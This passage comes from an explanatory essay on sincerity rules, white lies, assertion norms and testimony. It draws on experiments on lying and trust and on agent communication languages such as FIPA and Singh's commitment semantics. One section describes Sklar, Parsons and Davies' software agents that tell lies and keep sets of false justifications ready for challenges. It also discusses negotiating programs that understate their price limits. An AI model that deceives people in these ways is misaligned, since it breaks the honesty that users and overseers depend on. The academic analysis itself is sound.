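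The evidence that people also react less to unwelcome feedback is weaker. Schwardmann and van der Weele's 2016 draft reported that people who expected an interview responded less to objective feedback than the control group did, but this claim is not in the abstract of the published article.

*Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* reports indirect evidence against Trivers's theory that self-deception exists to make people more convincing. In a task in which people tried to tell convincing lies and detect those of others, participants more prone to self-deception were less credible as senders. The evidence is indirect because the study measured a general tendency to self-deception, while Trivers's theory concerns people who have come to believe the particular thing they are trying to convey.

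None of these experiments shows what a belief-only rule would do to people. Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants were free to exaggerate, and they became overconfident anyway. Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for signs that people had adjusted their beliefs to feel less guilty about lying and found none, but they found some suggestive evidence that people wanted to be more persuasive. So an aversion to lying may not be the cause of the overconfidence. A more direct test of Christiano's claim would compare contestants who can state any number with contestants whose private estimate the experimenter reads out to the employer. If he is right, the second group should be more overconfident, because they have no other way to improve the number.

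### What a rule about inquiry could require

A rule meant to keep Ben well informed would have to cover how Ana investigates as well as what she says. It can't require her to find out everything, because collecting evidence takes time and hers may be limited. It would also be unfair to treat every gap in her knowledge as dishonest.

She gained an advantage because her decision to leave depended on which way the evidence pointed. If she always left after the first sign, good or bad, Ben would know less, but he would still go to the conference with probability 0.5, the same as if she always stayed to the end, so she would gain nothing. A reasonable rule might therefore let her leave whenever she likes, as long as she would also have left had the evidence so far pointed the other way.

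Medicine has a rule with a similar purpose. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major biomedical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and that departing from the registered design makes the study invalid. This prevents researchers from stopping when they like the results, but not from registering a slanted design. The prosecutor's investigation would satisfy the rule because the judge knew its design in advance, yet the judge still convicted twice as many people as were guilty.

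Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must also disclose important evidence that favours the accused. This duty covers evidence they have, but they still decide which tests to order and which witnesses to question.

Letting the receiver investigate too may work better. Brocas and Carrillo extend their model so that the decision-maker can pay to learn the truth. If the price is low enough, the leader keeps collecting evidence until the decision-maker no longer finds it worth paying. The decision-maker never uses the option, but having it improves her decisions, and the leader's advantage disappears as the price falls to zero. Ben would benefit in the same way from a recording of his talk, even if he never watched it.

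Biased updating needs a different remedy, which is to make Ana give her evidence along with her posterior. Ben can then redo the calculation and notice if she has weighed the signs badly. This won't recover signs she has forgotten, so for those she would need notes made at the time. With messengers, the rule would have to apply to whoever chose the messenger, so that Ana could not send Carla to Ben without adding what she knows herself.

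Some of these requirements would be easier to enforce than sincerity, because Ben can see Ana leave the room but can't see what she believes.

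## What happens to white lies

Ana assigns a probability of 0.3 to Ben's talk having been good, so none of the three rules allows her to tell him it was good, even if hearing that would make him feel much better. The rules differ in what else they allow her to do.

Under the broadcast rule, Ben receives her figure without asking. Under the full-answer rule, she has to say 0.3 if he asks, but she can add other things she believes, such as that the topic was difficult or that she enjoys working with him. Ben can also avoid hearing the figure by not asking. The sincerity rule gives her the most freedom, because she can choose her words or say nothing.

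### What Ana can say instead

People who want to be honest without hurting anybody often control how much they disclose, according to *Honest Behavior* (2023), a review of research on honesty. Ana could tell Ben that people listened closely to the opening of his talk. If he takes this as a remark about the opening, he has a real reason to be pleased. But if she hopes he will conclude that the whole talk went well, she is telling him a half-truth, which may have the same effect as a white lie. The sincerity rule permits both because her words are the same either way.

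She could also change the subject and ask whether he would like a drink. A question asserts nothing, so she doesn't have to believe anything to ask it. This works if Ben was only making conversation, but if he really wanted to know, he will notice that she hasn't answered.

Openly declining to answer is riskier than staying silent. "I'd rather not say" is true, but it rules out the innocent explanations for silence, such as that Ana didn't hear the question. She would do better to say that she never comments on colleagues' talks, though under the sincerity rule she can say this only if she believes it.

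A courtesy can be so routine that it transfers no belief about what it praises. Suppose everybody in Ana's department says "Lovely talk!" to every speaker, and Ben knows it. He will hear the phrase whether his talk was good or bad, so hearing it multiplies his odds by 1/1 and leaves his probability that the talk was good at 0.5. At most, he learns that Ana is following the custom and perhaps that she wishes him well.

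Whether a belief-only rule allows the phrase depends on what it means in the shared language. If it has its literal meaning, Ana would be asserting something she disbelieves, so the rule forbids it even though it fools nobody. If everyone understands it as "I wish you well", she can say it whenever she wishes him well. A visitor who doesn't know the custom may still take it literally and form a false belief. The phrase also stops being empty if people leave it out after the very worst talks, because leaving it out then tells the speaker that the talk was very bad.

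Agents that can only transmit their beliefs also couldn't use courtesies that assert nothing. "Thank you" is neither true nor false, so nobody can believe it. Ana could report that she is grateful, but thanking people also acknowledges what they have done, and one can do that politely without feeling much gratitude. Congratulating someone likewise acknowledges an achievement as well as reporting pleasure in it. These agents would also lose many jokes, since jokes often depend on saying something that neither person believes. If Ana tells Ben with a grin that the people who walked out must have gone to fetch their friends, she hasn't lied to him, and he may feel better.

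A sincerity rule covers only assertions, so in ordinary conversation it would still allow thanks and jokes. Agents that can only transmit their beliefs lose both because their vocabulary is limited. A sentinel that can transmit only probabilities about an intruder, for example, cannot thank the other sentinels for their help. FIPA's agents can make requests as well as reports, but the standard has no message type for thanks.

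### When silence can spare Ben's feelings

The effect of silence, which looks like the safest substitute for a white lie, depends on when else Ana is silent. Suppose she answers only when her posterior is above 0.5, which means she saw at least two favourable signs. This happens after 78.4 per cent of good talks and 21.6 per cent of bad ones. If she is silent and Ben knows her habit, his probability that the talk was good falls to 0.216, as in the first step of the unravelling argument.

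This is lower than her own belief of 0.3, so he would have felt better if she had shared it. From her silence, he can't tell whether she saw one favourable sign or none, and he has to allow for the worse case.

Now suppose that Ana also stays silent half the time when she has good news, because she is busy or doesn't feel like talking. Her silence has a probability of 0.216 + 0.784/2 = 0.608 after a good talk and 0.784 + 0.216/2 = 0.892 after a bad one. Ben's probability becomes:

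0.608 ÷ (0.608 + 0.892) = 0.405

He now thinks better of the talk than she does. Their estimates would match if she withheld about 17 per cent of her good news for unrelated reasons. If she withheld less than that, her silence would leave him with a lower opinion of the talk than hearing her actual belief would, at least when she saw one favourable sign.

If Ana never answers such questions, Ben learns nothing from her silence and stays at 0.5. This protects him from her opinion, but she has to withhold praise after good talks too, and he gets no help deciding whether to repeat a talk or rewrite it.

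None of these habits raises Ben's credence that the talk was good above 0.5. Silence can keep bad news from him, but a successful white lie would make him think it was good.

Silence can also reassure Ben if he expects Ana to speak up when something is wrong. Suppose she normally comments only on talks she thinks were bad. If she says nothing, Ben's probability rises to 0.784. If she once stayed quiet about a talk she thought was bad, she could please him as much as a white lie would, without asserting anything. But she would be deceiving him just as much, and her silence would become less effective if she did this often.

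### Trading information against kindness

The psychologist Erica Yoon and her colleagues have modelled how people choose words in situations like Ana's. In their model, a polite speaker has three goals: to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as someone who cares about both. The speaker tends to choose the remark that serves the weighted mixture of these goals best. With only the first two, a simplified version of the score for each remark is:

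score = (1 − k) × ln(probability the listener gives to the truth) + k × (average quality the listener infers)

Here k is the weight on kindness, from 0 to 1, and ln is the natural logarithm, which heavily penalises a remark that leaves the truth looking very unlikely.

For illustration, let talks be terrible, poor, good or excellent, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and let Ben think all four equally likely. Ana is sure that his was poor. "It was bad" covers terrible and poor talks, while "It wasn't terrible" covers everything except terrible ones. "It was good" covers good and excellent talks, but suppose Ben allows a probability of 0.05 that she is using the word loosely about a poor one. The scores are then:

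| Remark | Probability of the truth | Average quality inferred | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 0.5 | Score if k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was bad" | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.33 | 2.00 | −1.10 | 0.45 | 1.69 |
| "It was good" | 0.05 | 2.43 | −3.00 | −0.29 | 1.88 |

If Ana cares only about informing Ben, she says that the talk was bad. If she cares equally about informing him and being kind, she says that it wasn't terrible. She lies only if she gives kindness a weight above about 0.82. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, people choosing words for a speaker with both goals often picked negated phrases like this when the work was poor.

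The sincerity rule would remove only the last row. Even if Ana cared only about Ben's feelings, she would then say that the talk wasn't terrible. The average quality Ben inferred would fall from 2.43 to 2, but on these figures most of the kindness would remain.

But the figures assume that Ben takes the remark at face value. If he knows that Ana can't lie and would have said "good" if she could, he will work out that the talk was poor, by the same reasoning that makes disclosure games unravel. The rule also affects the third goal. Ana can still get credit for putting things gently, but not for resisting the temptation to lie, since she can't lie. Under the full-answer rule, the table would no longer apply, because Ana would have to give her probability for whatever Ben asked about.

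### What a kind lie can do

Emma Levine, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, discusses a case close to Ben's, in which someone has given a presentation and can no longer improve it or learn from criticism. She thinks most people would say a lie benefits the presenter by sparing him needless pain. If Ben is about to retire and this was his last talk, Ana's 0.3 is no use to him.

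This kind of lie is hard to replace with something honest, because the comfort comes from believing it. Ana could tell him she wants to cheer him up, and he might appreciate that, but he would still think the talk had gone badly.

Other well-meant falsehoods keep a secret for a while. If Jacobo is planning a surprise party for Teresa and she asks what he is doing on Saturday, he can truthfully say he has some shopping to do. If she asks whether he is planning a party, he can't deny it, and if he would have said no had there been no party, his silence gives it away.

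Privacy raises the same problem with more at stake. Suppose a colleague asks Carla whether she is ill. If she were healthy, she would say no, so refusing to answer nearly amounts to admitting that she is ill. She can keep an illness private only if she also refuses such questions when she is well. Lying would be easier, and many people would think she was entitled to do it.

The hardest case is a lie that protects someone. Suppose Carla is hiding in Ana's house from a violent man, who comes to the door and asks whether she is there. Lying to him is not a white lie in the usual sense, because it protects Carla and works against him, but the sincerity rule still forbids it. Silence works only if Ana would also have stayed silent if Carla were not there. The full-answer rule is much worse, because it would require Ana to tell him that Carla is there.

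### What a kind lie costs

If Ben is giving the same talk again next week, a comforting lie deprives him of the chance to fix it. Even if he isn't, he might prefer to know the truth. Ana would be deciding for him that his feelings matter more than an accurate view of his work, and she could be wrong about which he cares about more. People who discover that somebody lied to them for their own good often resent it for this reason.

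White lies also make sincere praise worth less. Suppose that Ana says "It was good" whenever her posterior is above 0.5 and never otherwise. Her praise then takes Ben to 0.784. If she also says it half the time when her posterior is below 0.5, he hears it after 89.2 per cent of good talks and 60.8 per cent of bad ones, and if he knows this, he only reaches:

0.892 ÷ (0.892 + 0.608) = 0.595

If she tells every speaker that the talk was good, her praise gives Ben no evidence about his own, and his credence that it was good stays at 0.5. Her white lies also harm everyone who gave a good talk and would have liked to hear so from somebody they could believe. The more common the lies become, the less they comfort Ben.

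A belief-only rule prevents this loss. If Ben knows that Ana can't tell white lies, he can take her praise seriously when she gives it. Whether that is worth more than the comfort of a white lie depends on how often she would have lied and how much he uses her opinion. In a department where nobody acts on feedback, the case for the rule is weak.

### Software agents that may lie

Some designers of software agents began with a version of the sincerity rule and then looked for a way to relax it. In Parsons and colleagues' dialogue system, an agent could assert only propositions it could support with an argument from its own beliefs or from what the other agent had said publicly. In the strictest version, the agent also could not have any undefeated reason to doubt the argument. Other agents could challenge any assertion, and the speaker then had to give its reasons. The restriction on lying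 made challenges simple to answer, because a truthful agent always had reasons to give.

Sklar, Parsons and Davies, in *When is it okay to lie?*, argue that agents sometimes need to contradict their beliefs for socially acceptable reasons. Their examples include a wife who tells a white lie to hide her plans for a surprise party and a parent who uses reverse psychology to get a child to eat vegetables. They let an agent assert a lie, p, if it meets two conditions:

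1. Its beliefs, together with the other agent's public statements, support the denial of p.
2. The same material, together with a set J of false justifications, supports p.

J contains claims the agent doesn't believe but keeps ready in case somebody challenges the lie. If Ana told Ben his talk was good, he might ask why people had left, so her J could contain the claim that they had a train to catch. J can also contain the lie itself, in which case Ana insists that the talk was good without giving a reason.

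In Sklar and colleagues' system, a liar has to use the ordinary "assert" message, but it meets different conditions for sending it than an honest agent does. They could not add a separate "lie" message because every message displays its type, so an agent that sent one would reveal that it was lying.

Keeping up a lie is harder than telling it. A challenge may force the agent to tell further lies, and these may conflict with truths it wants to assert later. Sklar and colleagues therefore give each lie a lifetime, which ends when the agent retracts it. The agent also keeps a separate J for each listener to remember what it has told whom. This doesn't help if the listeners talk to each other. For example, if Carla tells Ben that nobody had a train to catch, he may discover Ana's lie.

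One of their planned uses was a simulated classroom. The teacher asserts a wrong answer, the pupil contradicts it, and the teacher challenges the pupil to explain before admitting that the answer was wrong. A sincerity rule would do little harm to this lesson, because the teacher could ask the pupil what was wrong with the answer without asserting it. The lie about the surprise party also has a natural end, when the guests jump out. But Ana may have to keep up a white lie about Ben's talk for as long as she knows him.

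Sklar and colleagues also give the example of a car buyer who understates how much she can spend. Her lie helps her at the seller's expense, so it is not a white lie, although many people would accept it as part of bargaining. They show how an agent could lie without contradicting itself in front of a listener, but they leave open when an agent should lie, and they had not yet tested whether letting agents lie was useful.

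### How willing people are to tell white lies

A ban on white lies would change little if people already avoided them. *White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012) distinguishes "altruistic" white lies, which help someone else at the liar's expense, from "Pareto" white lies, which help both people. In the experiment, a sender learned that a die had landed on 2 and told a receiver, truthfully or not, which number had come up. The receiver then chose a number. In one version, both would get $20 if the receiver chose 2 and $30 otherwise. A lie that the receiver believed would therefore have earned each an extra $10, yet 35 per cent of the 102 senders told the truth.

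*Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (Cartwright, Xue and Brown, 2020) collects the results of this and similar experiments. About as many of Erat and Gneezy's senders told a small selfish lie as a generous one. When lying would cost the sender $1 and give the receiver $10, 33 per cent lied. When it would gain the sender $1 and cost the receiver $5, 37 per cent lied.

Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people are averse to lying, whatever the consequences. But a sender who expects the receiver to choose a number other than the one in the message can earn the extra money by telling the truth. Vanberg (2015), in *Who never tells a lie?*, points out that the receivers didn't know how the payments worked, so the senders had little reason to expect them to follow the message. The instructions may also have led some senders to think that the receivers knew a wrong guess paid more.

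In a later version of the paper, Vanberg repeated the experiment with 106 senders and asked what they had expected the receiver to do. Thirty-two told the truth, but 24 of them expected the receiver to choose another number, and 19 of those 24 said they had picked their message to earn as much as possible. From this, Vanberg estimates that only 6 to 16 per cent of people avoid lying for its own sake. The answers are only suggestive, since the senders had no financial reason to answer accurately. The sincerity rule would not have stopped those 19 senders, who told the truth and hoped the receiver wouldn't act on it.

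The 2015 paper had already described a different experiment, in which 36 people in fixed pairs knew that both partners would always earn the same amount. The sender lied in all 72 cases where a wrong guess paid more. In another version, with 40 people, receivers could say in advance whether they would follow the message. Vanberg found that the sender lied whenever the receiver promised to follow it and a wrong guess paid more.

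Other experimental designs have produced very different results. In *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (Capraro and colleagues, 2015), participants reported which of two groups they belonged to, and the payments depended only on that report. A true report paid the participant and another person 10 cents each. When a lie paid them 15 cents each, 83 per cent of participants lied, but when it paid the liar 9 cents and the other person 30, only 23 per cent did.

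An experiment by Julie Rosaz and Marie Claire Villeval, which Cartwright and colleagues review, is closer to Ana's situation because the lies were about somebody's work. Supervisors marked workers on a letter-counting task and could report a better or worse performance than they had seen. Supervisors gave a false mark in 41 of the 111 cases (37 per cent) where it would have benefited both them and the worker. They told selfish lies at almost the same rate, in 29 of 74 cases (39 per cent).

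Cartwright and colleagues also ran an experiment in Britain and China. One person guessed the results of ten coin tosses, and another tossed the coin in private and recorded how many guesses were right. In one version, both were paid for each correct guess reported, so the second person could have reported ten without risk of being caught. The average report was 5.8 in Britain and 6.1 in China, while honest reports would average 5. People seem to have exaggerated a little but rarely reported ten, which would have paid the most.

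The results of these studies vary too much to give a single rate of white lying, ranging from slight exaggeration to universal lying. But they suggest that a sincerity rule would forbid lies that many people are willing to tell when they are confident that lying will help.

The studies also involve money, which makes the lies easier to replace with true statements. Erat and Gneezy's senders could choose only among six messages about the die. If they had been free to write their own, they could have told the receiver that both would earn more if the receiver chose any number except 2. This would have worked better than a lie and satisfied all three rules. Ana has no such message, because the benefit to Ben would be the belief that the talk was good.

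### What white lies do to trust

*Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) reports four studies testing whether a habit of white lies makes people trust each other less. It distinguishes trust in someone's benevolence, which is confidence that they wish you well, from trust in their integrity, which includes confidence that they tell the truth.

Levine and Schweitzer measured the first kind of trust with a game in which one player decides how much money to pass to another and depends on the other to return some of it. People passed more money to someone who had told an altruistic lie, whether they had been told the lie themselves or had only observed it. Lies that benefited both sides also increased trust. When the researchers separated the liar's intentions from the deception, the intentions affected trust far more than the deception did.

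To measure the second kind of trust, Levine and Schweitzer designed a game in which a player can either rely on what a partner says or verify it. They report that well-meant lies damaged this kind of trust, the opposite of the first result. The two findings are compatible. If Ben discovers that Ana lied to cheer him up, he may be more willing to ask her for help but less willing to believe her next compliment. Levine says that every lie, whatever its motive, makes people less willing to believe the liar.

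In the three studies in Levine and Schweitzer's *Are Liars Ethical?*, people judged those who told well-meant lies to be more moral than those who told the truth. The first study compared altruistic lies with selfish truths, so it doesn't show what people think of someone who tells the truth out of respect for the listener.

If Ana could only transmit her beliefs, Ben would still trust what she says, but she would lose one way of showing that she wishes him well. She could show it in other ways, such as helping him prepare his next talk, and these would also mean more to him than a sentence that takes her no effort.

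### Whether honesty hurts as much as people expect

People may tell white lies partly because they overestimate the harm honesty would do. Levine and Taya Cohen, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked some participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. According to Chicago Booth, the outcome was less bad than most people would imagine.

In the second experiment, people honestly answered difficult personal questions with someone close to them, and in the third, they gave someone close to them honest negative feedback. UChicago News reports in *People can afford to be more honest than they think* that in all three experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than they had expected.

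These participants could still choose their words and when to speak, as Ana can under the sincerity rule but not under the broadcast rule. Three days is also a short time. Even if people fear honesty more than they should, some honest remarks could still do real harm.

In *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, Le and colleagues (2025) also report that couples benefit both from being honest and from believing that their partners are, even if they misjudge each other's honesty. But Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, make an exception for honesty that causes unnecessary harm, such as telling people that you dislike their gift or cooking. They think well-meant lies may help preserve relationships in such cases. They also note that honest feedback does more good when the speaker makes it easy to take in.

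Ana can follow that advice under the sincerity rule by asking Ben whether he wants her opinion now, later or not at all, because she doesn't have to assert anything to ask. But if she asks only after bad talks, he will learn her opinion from the question, so she would have to ask after good talks too.

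## Human norms of assertion and the problem of checking sincerity

People expect one another to say what they believe, but human language doesn't stop them from saying something else. When Ana tells Ben what she thought of his talk, he relies on her to be sincere, and he usually can't check whether she was.

### What listeners expect of a speaker

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice set out what listeners take for granted when they assume that a speaker is cooperating with them. He grouped these expectations under four headings:

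- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or anything for which you lack adequate evidence.
- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The sincerity rule covers only part of the first maxim. It stops Ana from saying what she believes to be false, but it lets her repeat a rumour that she believes without evidence. FIPA's definition of informing adds something like the maxim of quantity, since the sender must not think that the receiver already has a view.

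Speakers who tell half-truths exploit the maxims that the sincerity rule leaves out. When John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino and she replies that Valentino has been ill, John assumes that her answer is relevant and tells him as much as he needs, so he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. A rule that included the maxim of quantity, which requires speakers to say as much as the listener needs, would forbid Mary's answer. But such a rule would be hard to write for software, because how much a listener needs depends on what he already knows and why he is asking.

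A speaker can also break a maxim so openly that the listener notices. If Ben asks Ana about his talk and she replies that the room had excellent lighting, he will probably work out that she didn't like the talk. She has conveyed her belief without asserting it, and the sincerity rule permits this as long as she thinks the lighting was excellent.

Other philosophers have asked a narrower question, which is what entitles somebody to assert a particular claim. Common answers are that she must believe it, that it must be true, and that she must know it. These answers give different verdicts on the following cases:

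| Assertion | Belief rule | Truth rule | Knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana believes that the talk was bad and says so, but it was good | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sartre's prisoner says that his comrade is in the cemetery, thinks he is elsewhere, and happens to be right | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A woman with one of a million lottery tickets says, before she hears the result, that hers has lost, and it has | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

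Timothy Williamson uses cases like the lottery to argue for the knowledge rule. The woman's ticket has almost certainly lost, yet it seems wrong for her to state flatly that it has. People also challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", which would be an odd challenge if belief were enough. One objection is that Ana did nothing wrong if she watched the talk carefully and misjudged it. Williamson can reply that she broke the rule but has a good excuse. Kent Bach prefers the belief rule and explains the lottery case differently. He thinks people should believe only what they know, so the woman is at fault for believing that her ticket has lost, not for saying what she believes.

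As Ana's three signs showed, the belief rule is the only one of the three that a careful speaker can be sure of following.

### How often people lie

In a 1996 study by Bella DePaulo and her colleagues, 77 American students and 70 other adults kept a diary of their lies for a week. The students recorded about two lies a day and the other adults about one.

People differ widely in how often they lie, which averages like these don't show. In a survey published in 2010, Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but about 60 per cent said they had told none, and about 5 per cent told half of all the lies, roughly 16 each. All these figures depend on people remembering and admitting their lies, and frequent liars may be the least reliable at reporting them.

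Timothy Levine (not Emma Levine, who studied well-meant lies) built his truth-default theory partly on this pattern. According to the theory, listeners don't consider whether a speaker is lying unless something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive or a conflict with what they already know. He also argues that speakers are honest by default and lie mainly when the truth would get in the way of what they want.

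Believing people by default makes sense if lies are rare and hard to spot. In a 2006 review of experiments on detecting lies, Charles Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judged 61 per cent of true statements and 47 per cent of lies. When half the statements are lies, as in many of these experiments, that gives an accuracy of 54 per cent, little better than tossing a coin. Suppose Ben is exactly this good at judging statements, and one in ten of the statements he hears is a lie:

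Judging each statement separately: 0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.596

Believing everything: 0.9

His suspicions would also hurt many honest people. He would correctly suspect 4.7 per cent of all statements and wrongly suspect 35.1 per cent (0.9 × 0.39), so about seven in eight of his suspicions would be mistaken. These numbers are only a rough guide, because he might become less suspicious where lies were rarer.

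A rival explanation, the Adaptive Lie Detector account, holds that listeners rely on clues about the particular statement when those clues are good, and otherwise on how honest people tend to be in that setting, rather than on a fixed default. Since the clues are usually poor and most people are usually honest, listeners mostly believe what they hear. The account also explains why people who expect a lot of deception, or who have trained to spot it, sometimes disbelieve honest speakers.

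Either way, Ben already gets much of the benefit of a sincerity rule from people who don't follow one. He is most vulnerable to deception on the few occasions when somebody has a strong reason to lie, and those may matter most to him.

### Whether testimony passes on beliefs

When one of Friston and colleagues' sentinels calls out, its belief passes to the others. On the transmission view of human testimony, knowledge passes from speaker to hearer in a similar way. Ben can learn something from Ana's testimony only if she knows it herself, because she can't give him knowledge she doesn't have. Whether testimony can create knowledge or only transmit it is one of the main questions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*.

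Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* begins with a challenge to the transmission view. A man with laryngitis needs help with his router, so his eight-year-old son phones the internet provider and repeats the instructions aloud. The boy doesn't understand them, but his father learns how to fix the router. Defenders of the view can reply that the boy is only relaying words, as a voicemail system does, and so isn't testifying.

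Jennifer Lackey's best-known case is harder to dismiss. Stella, who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds, has believed in creationism on faith since childhood, though she accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her. Because she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports, she reads carefully in the library and then tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her and seem to know it as a result, though Stella neither knows nor believes it.

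The sincerity rule would forbid Stella's lesson, and by the traditional definition she is lying. The full-answer rule would be worse for the class, because if a pupil asked whether humans had evolved from *Homo erectus*, Stella would have to give her own probability, which might be close to 0. In this case the pupils are better informed because their teacher doesn't transmit her beliefs.

One defence of the transmission view, from Paul Faulkner, is that somebody earlier in the chain knew that humans evolved, such as the biologists whose books Stella read, and she passed their knowledge on. Carter and Nickel respond with a story in which nobody earlier in the chain has the belief either. Three devout physicists set out to show that a certain particle doesn't exist, because its existence would contradict their religion. One of them detects it and submits the result to a journal. The other two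 repeat the experiment, get the same result and recommend publication, but all three keep their faith and still don't believe the particle exists. Stella then teaches the result to an older class. The story is far-fetched, but it counts against Faulkner's principle as long as it is possible.

Robert Audi poses a dilemma. If the pupils rely on Stella's word alone, and she would teach whatever the school required, they are too lucky to count as knowing. If they have good reason to think the school teaches only what is true, they do know, but not purely from her testimony. Carter and Nickel's second story is partly an answer to this, because the physics course is optional and Stella chooses its content herself.

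Sebastian Kletzl suggests that Stella's statement may be short for "according to biologists, modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*". Similarly, a lecturer on Plato may say "the forms are eternal" to mean that Plato thought so, and if asked to justify the statement, she would point to the text. Stella believes that biologists hold this view of human evolution, so on Kletzl's reading she has obeyed the sincerity rule after all.

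His suggestion would also work for belief-only agents. An agent that disagrees with the evidence can still report the evidence, much as Çatal and colleagues' agents can share their latest observation instead of their overall belief.

Richard Moran doubts that testimony is mainly a way of learning what somebody believes. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he contrasts telling with giving evidence. If Ben only wanted evidence of Ana's state of mind, he might do better to read her diary, which she didn't write for his benefit. But when Ana tells him that the talk was bad, she gives him her assurance that it was, and he can hold her responsible if she is wrong.

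On Moran's view, an assurance has to come from someone who was free not to give it. Under the broadcast rule, the strictest rule for belief-only communication, Ana's probabilities reach Ben whether or not she chooses to share them. They give him excellent evidence, as a thermometer reading would, but no assurance, because she isn't vouching for them.

Lackey objects that Ana's assurance doesn't explain how Ben comes to know anything. If Carla overhears the conversation, she learns as much about the talk as Ben does, even though Ana has assured her of nothing. And if Ana were a hopeless judge of talks, her assurance would give Ben no knowledge. In both cases, what the listener learns seems to depend on how reliable Ana's words are. Moran's defenders can accept this and still point out that, if Ana was careless, only Ben can complain that she let him down.

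### Why outsiders cannot test a sincerity rule

Some designers of agent languages also came to treat an assertion as something a speaker answers for, because they could not test whether an agent believed what it asserted.

Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* considers open systems, in which programs from different makers serve different interests. If a deal goes wrong in an online market, someone must be able to tell which program broke the rules. FIPA's rule for informing, like Arcol's before it, refers to what the sender believes, which nobody can check without access to the program's internals.

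Even access to a program's internals may not reveal what it believes. A delivery program might store the word "raining" in a file labelled "beliefs" but send out its vans with their roofs open. It believes that it is raining if we judge by the file, but not if we judge by its behaviour. Many useful programs have no such file, and their makers could claim whatever beliefs would make the programs' messages comply with a sincerity requirement. Singh argues that under current theories nobody can determine a program's beliefs, even with full knowledge of its design. He concludes that definitions based purely on beliefs and intentions can't serve as requirements on agents or their designers.

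He also objects on philosophical grounds that beliefs are private while communication is public, and that an act of communication has an effect even if the person lacks the "right" beliefs. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they meant by it. Clicking "submit" on a shopping site authorises the payment even if the buyer was distracted.

The difficulty is worst where agents have opposing interests. In *FIPA Communicative Acts in Defeasible Logic*, Boella, Governatori and colleagues accept that the sincerity condition may suit cooperative agents but call it clearly wrong for negotiation and persuasion. Suppose a buyer's program tells a seller's program that it can't pay more than $300, when its limit is $400. FIPA's principles let the seller's program assume that the message is sincere, which would be reckless in a market. But if it doesn't assume this, the programs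 are no longer using the language as FIPA defined it.

Even honest bargaining is awkward in FIPA's language. Negotiators often finish by repeating what they have agreed, for example "so that's 50 boxes for $5". An agent can't do this, because it can't inform another of something it thinks the other already believes. Boella and colleagues add that FIPA's definitions don't specify what happens when an agent takes back an earlier assertion, as people often do in an argument.

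### Assertions as public commitments

Singh proposes to define each message by the commitments it creates. A commitment has a debtor, who makes it, a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it, and a group within which it holds. When agent x informs agent y that p, x takes on these commitments:

C(x, y, p): x is committed to y that p is true

C(x, y, xBp): x is committed to y that x believes p

C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇒ p): x is committed to the group G that if it informs y of p, then p is true

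Singh takes the speaker's three commitments from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who says something implicitly claims that it is true, that she is sincere and that she is justified in saying it. In Singh's account, the last amounts to a claim that the speaker has reason to know what it is talking about. The commitments also resemble the truth, belief and knowledge rules for assertion. Singh doesn't have to choose between those rules, because a speaker takes on all three obligations at once and can break one without breaking the others.

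Suppose a seller's program tells a buyer's program that a used van has never been in a crash. The buyer pays, and then finds a garage's record of a serious crash. The two kinds of definition treat this exchange differently:

| | FIPA | Singh |
|---|---|---|
| The seller sends the message | The seller must believe that there was no crash | The seller commits itself to there having been no crash, to believing this and to having reason to know it |
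| The buyer receives it | The buyer may conclude that the seller believes it | The buyer can hold the seller to it |
| The garage's record turns up | The seller broke the rule only if it didn't believe what it said, which the buyer can't establish | The seller has broken its commitment to the truth of the message, whatever it believed |
| What happens next | The definition is silent | The market's rules can require a refund |

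The refund would come from what Singh calls a metacommitment, a commitment about other commitments. For example, a market might require every seller to take back goods that it has described wrongly. Anyone who sees the messages can list who has committed to what and check the list against the facts, without inspecting the agents' programs.

Singh keeps the commitment to sincerity but concedes that others can rarely enforce it. An agent might reveal its insincerity by contradicting itself, for example if the seller's program told its insurer about the crash on the same day. Detecting insincerity reliably would require strong assumptions about how the program works, so Singh doesn't include sincerity among the commitments that observers test in open systems.

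Boella and colleagues describe a second way to repair FIPA's language. They keep its definitions but apply them to the public beliefs of the role each agent plays in the conversation, rather than to the agent's private beliefs. Once the seller's program has said that there was no crash, everyone may treat "the seller" as believing it until the program takes it back. Others can infer the program's private belief only by default, by assuming that it is sincere.

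*A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language based on Social Attitudes* describes definitions based on commitments as fully verifiable but not yet well enough formalised or understood. Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* later provided a logic that distinguishes taking a position on a fact from owing somebody an action. An agent can take a position for the sake of argument, so its commitment to a claim doesn't show that it believes the claim.

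The main thing commitments lose is the link to belief, because an agent can keep every commitment that others can check without believing what it says. Stella does this when she teaches evolution. So does a seller who says that a van has had no crashes without ever looking at its history, and happens to be right. A seller who checks carefully but relies on a forged record breaks its commitment to truth in good faith. The testable part of Singh's definition therefore passes liars who happen to be right and penalises honest mistakes. That may be acceptable in a market, where buyers mostly care about the van, but it would not satisfy somebody who wants to know what Ana really thinks.

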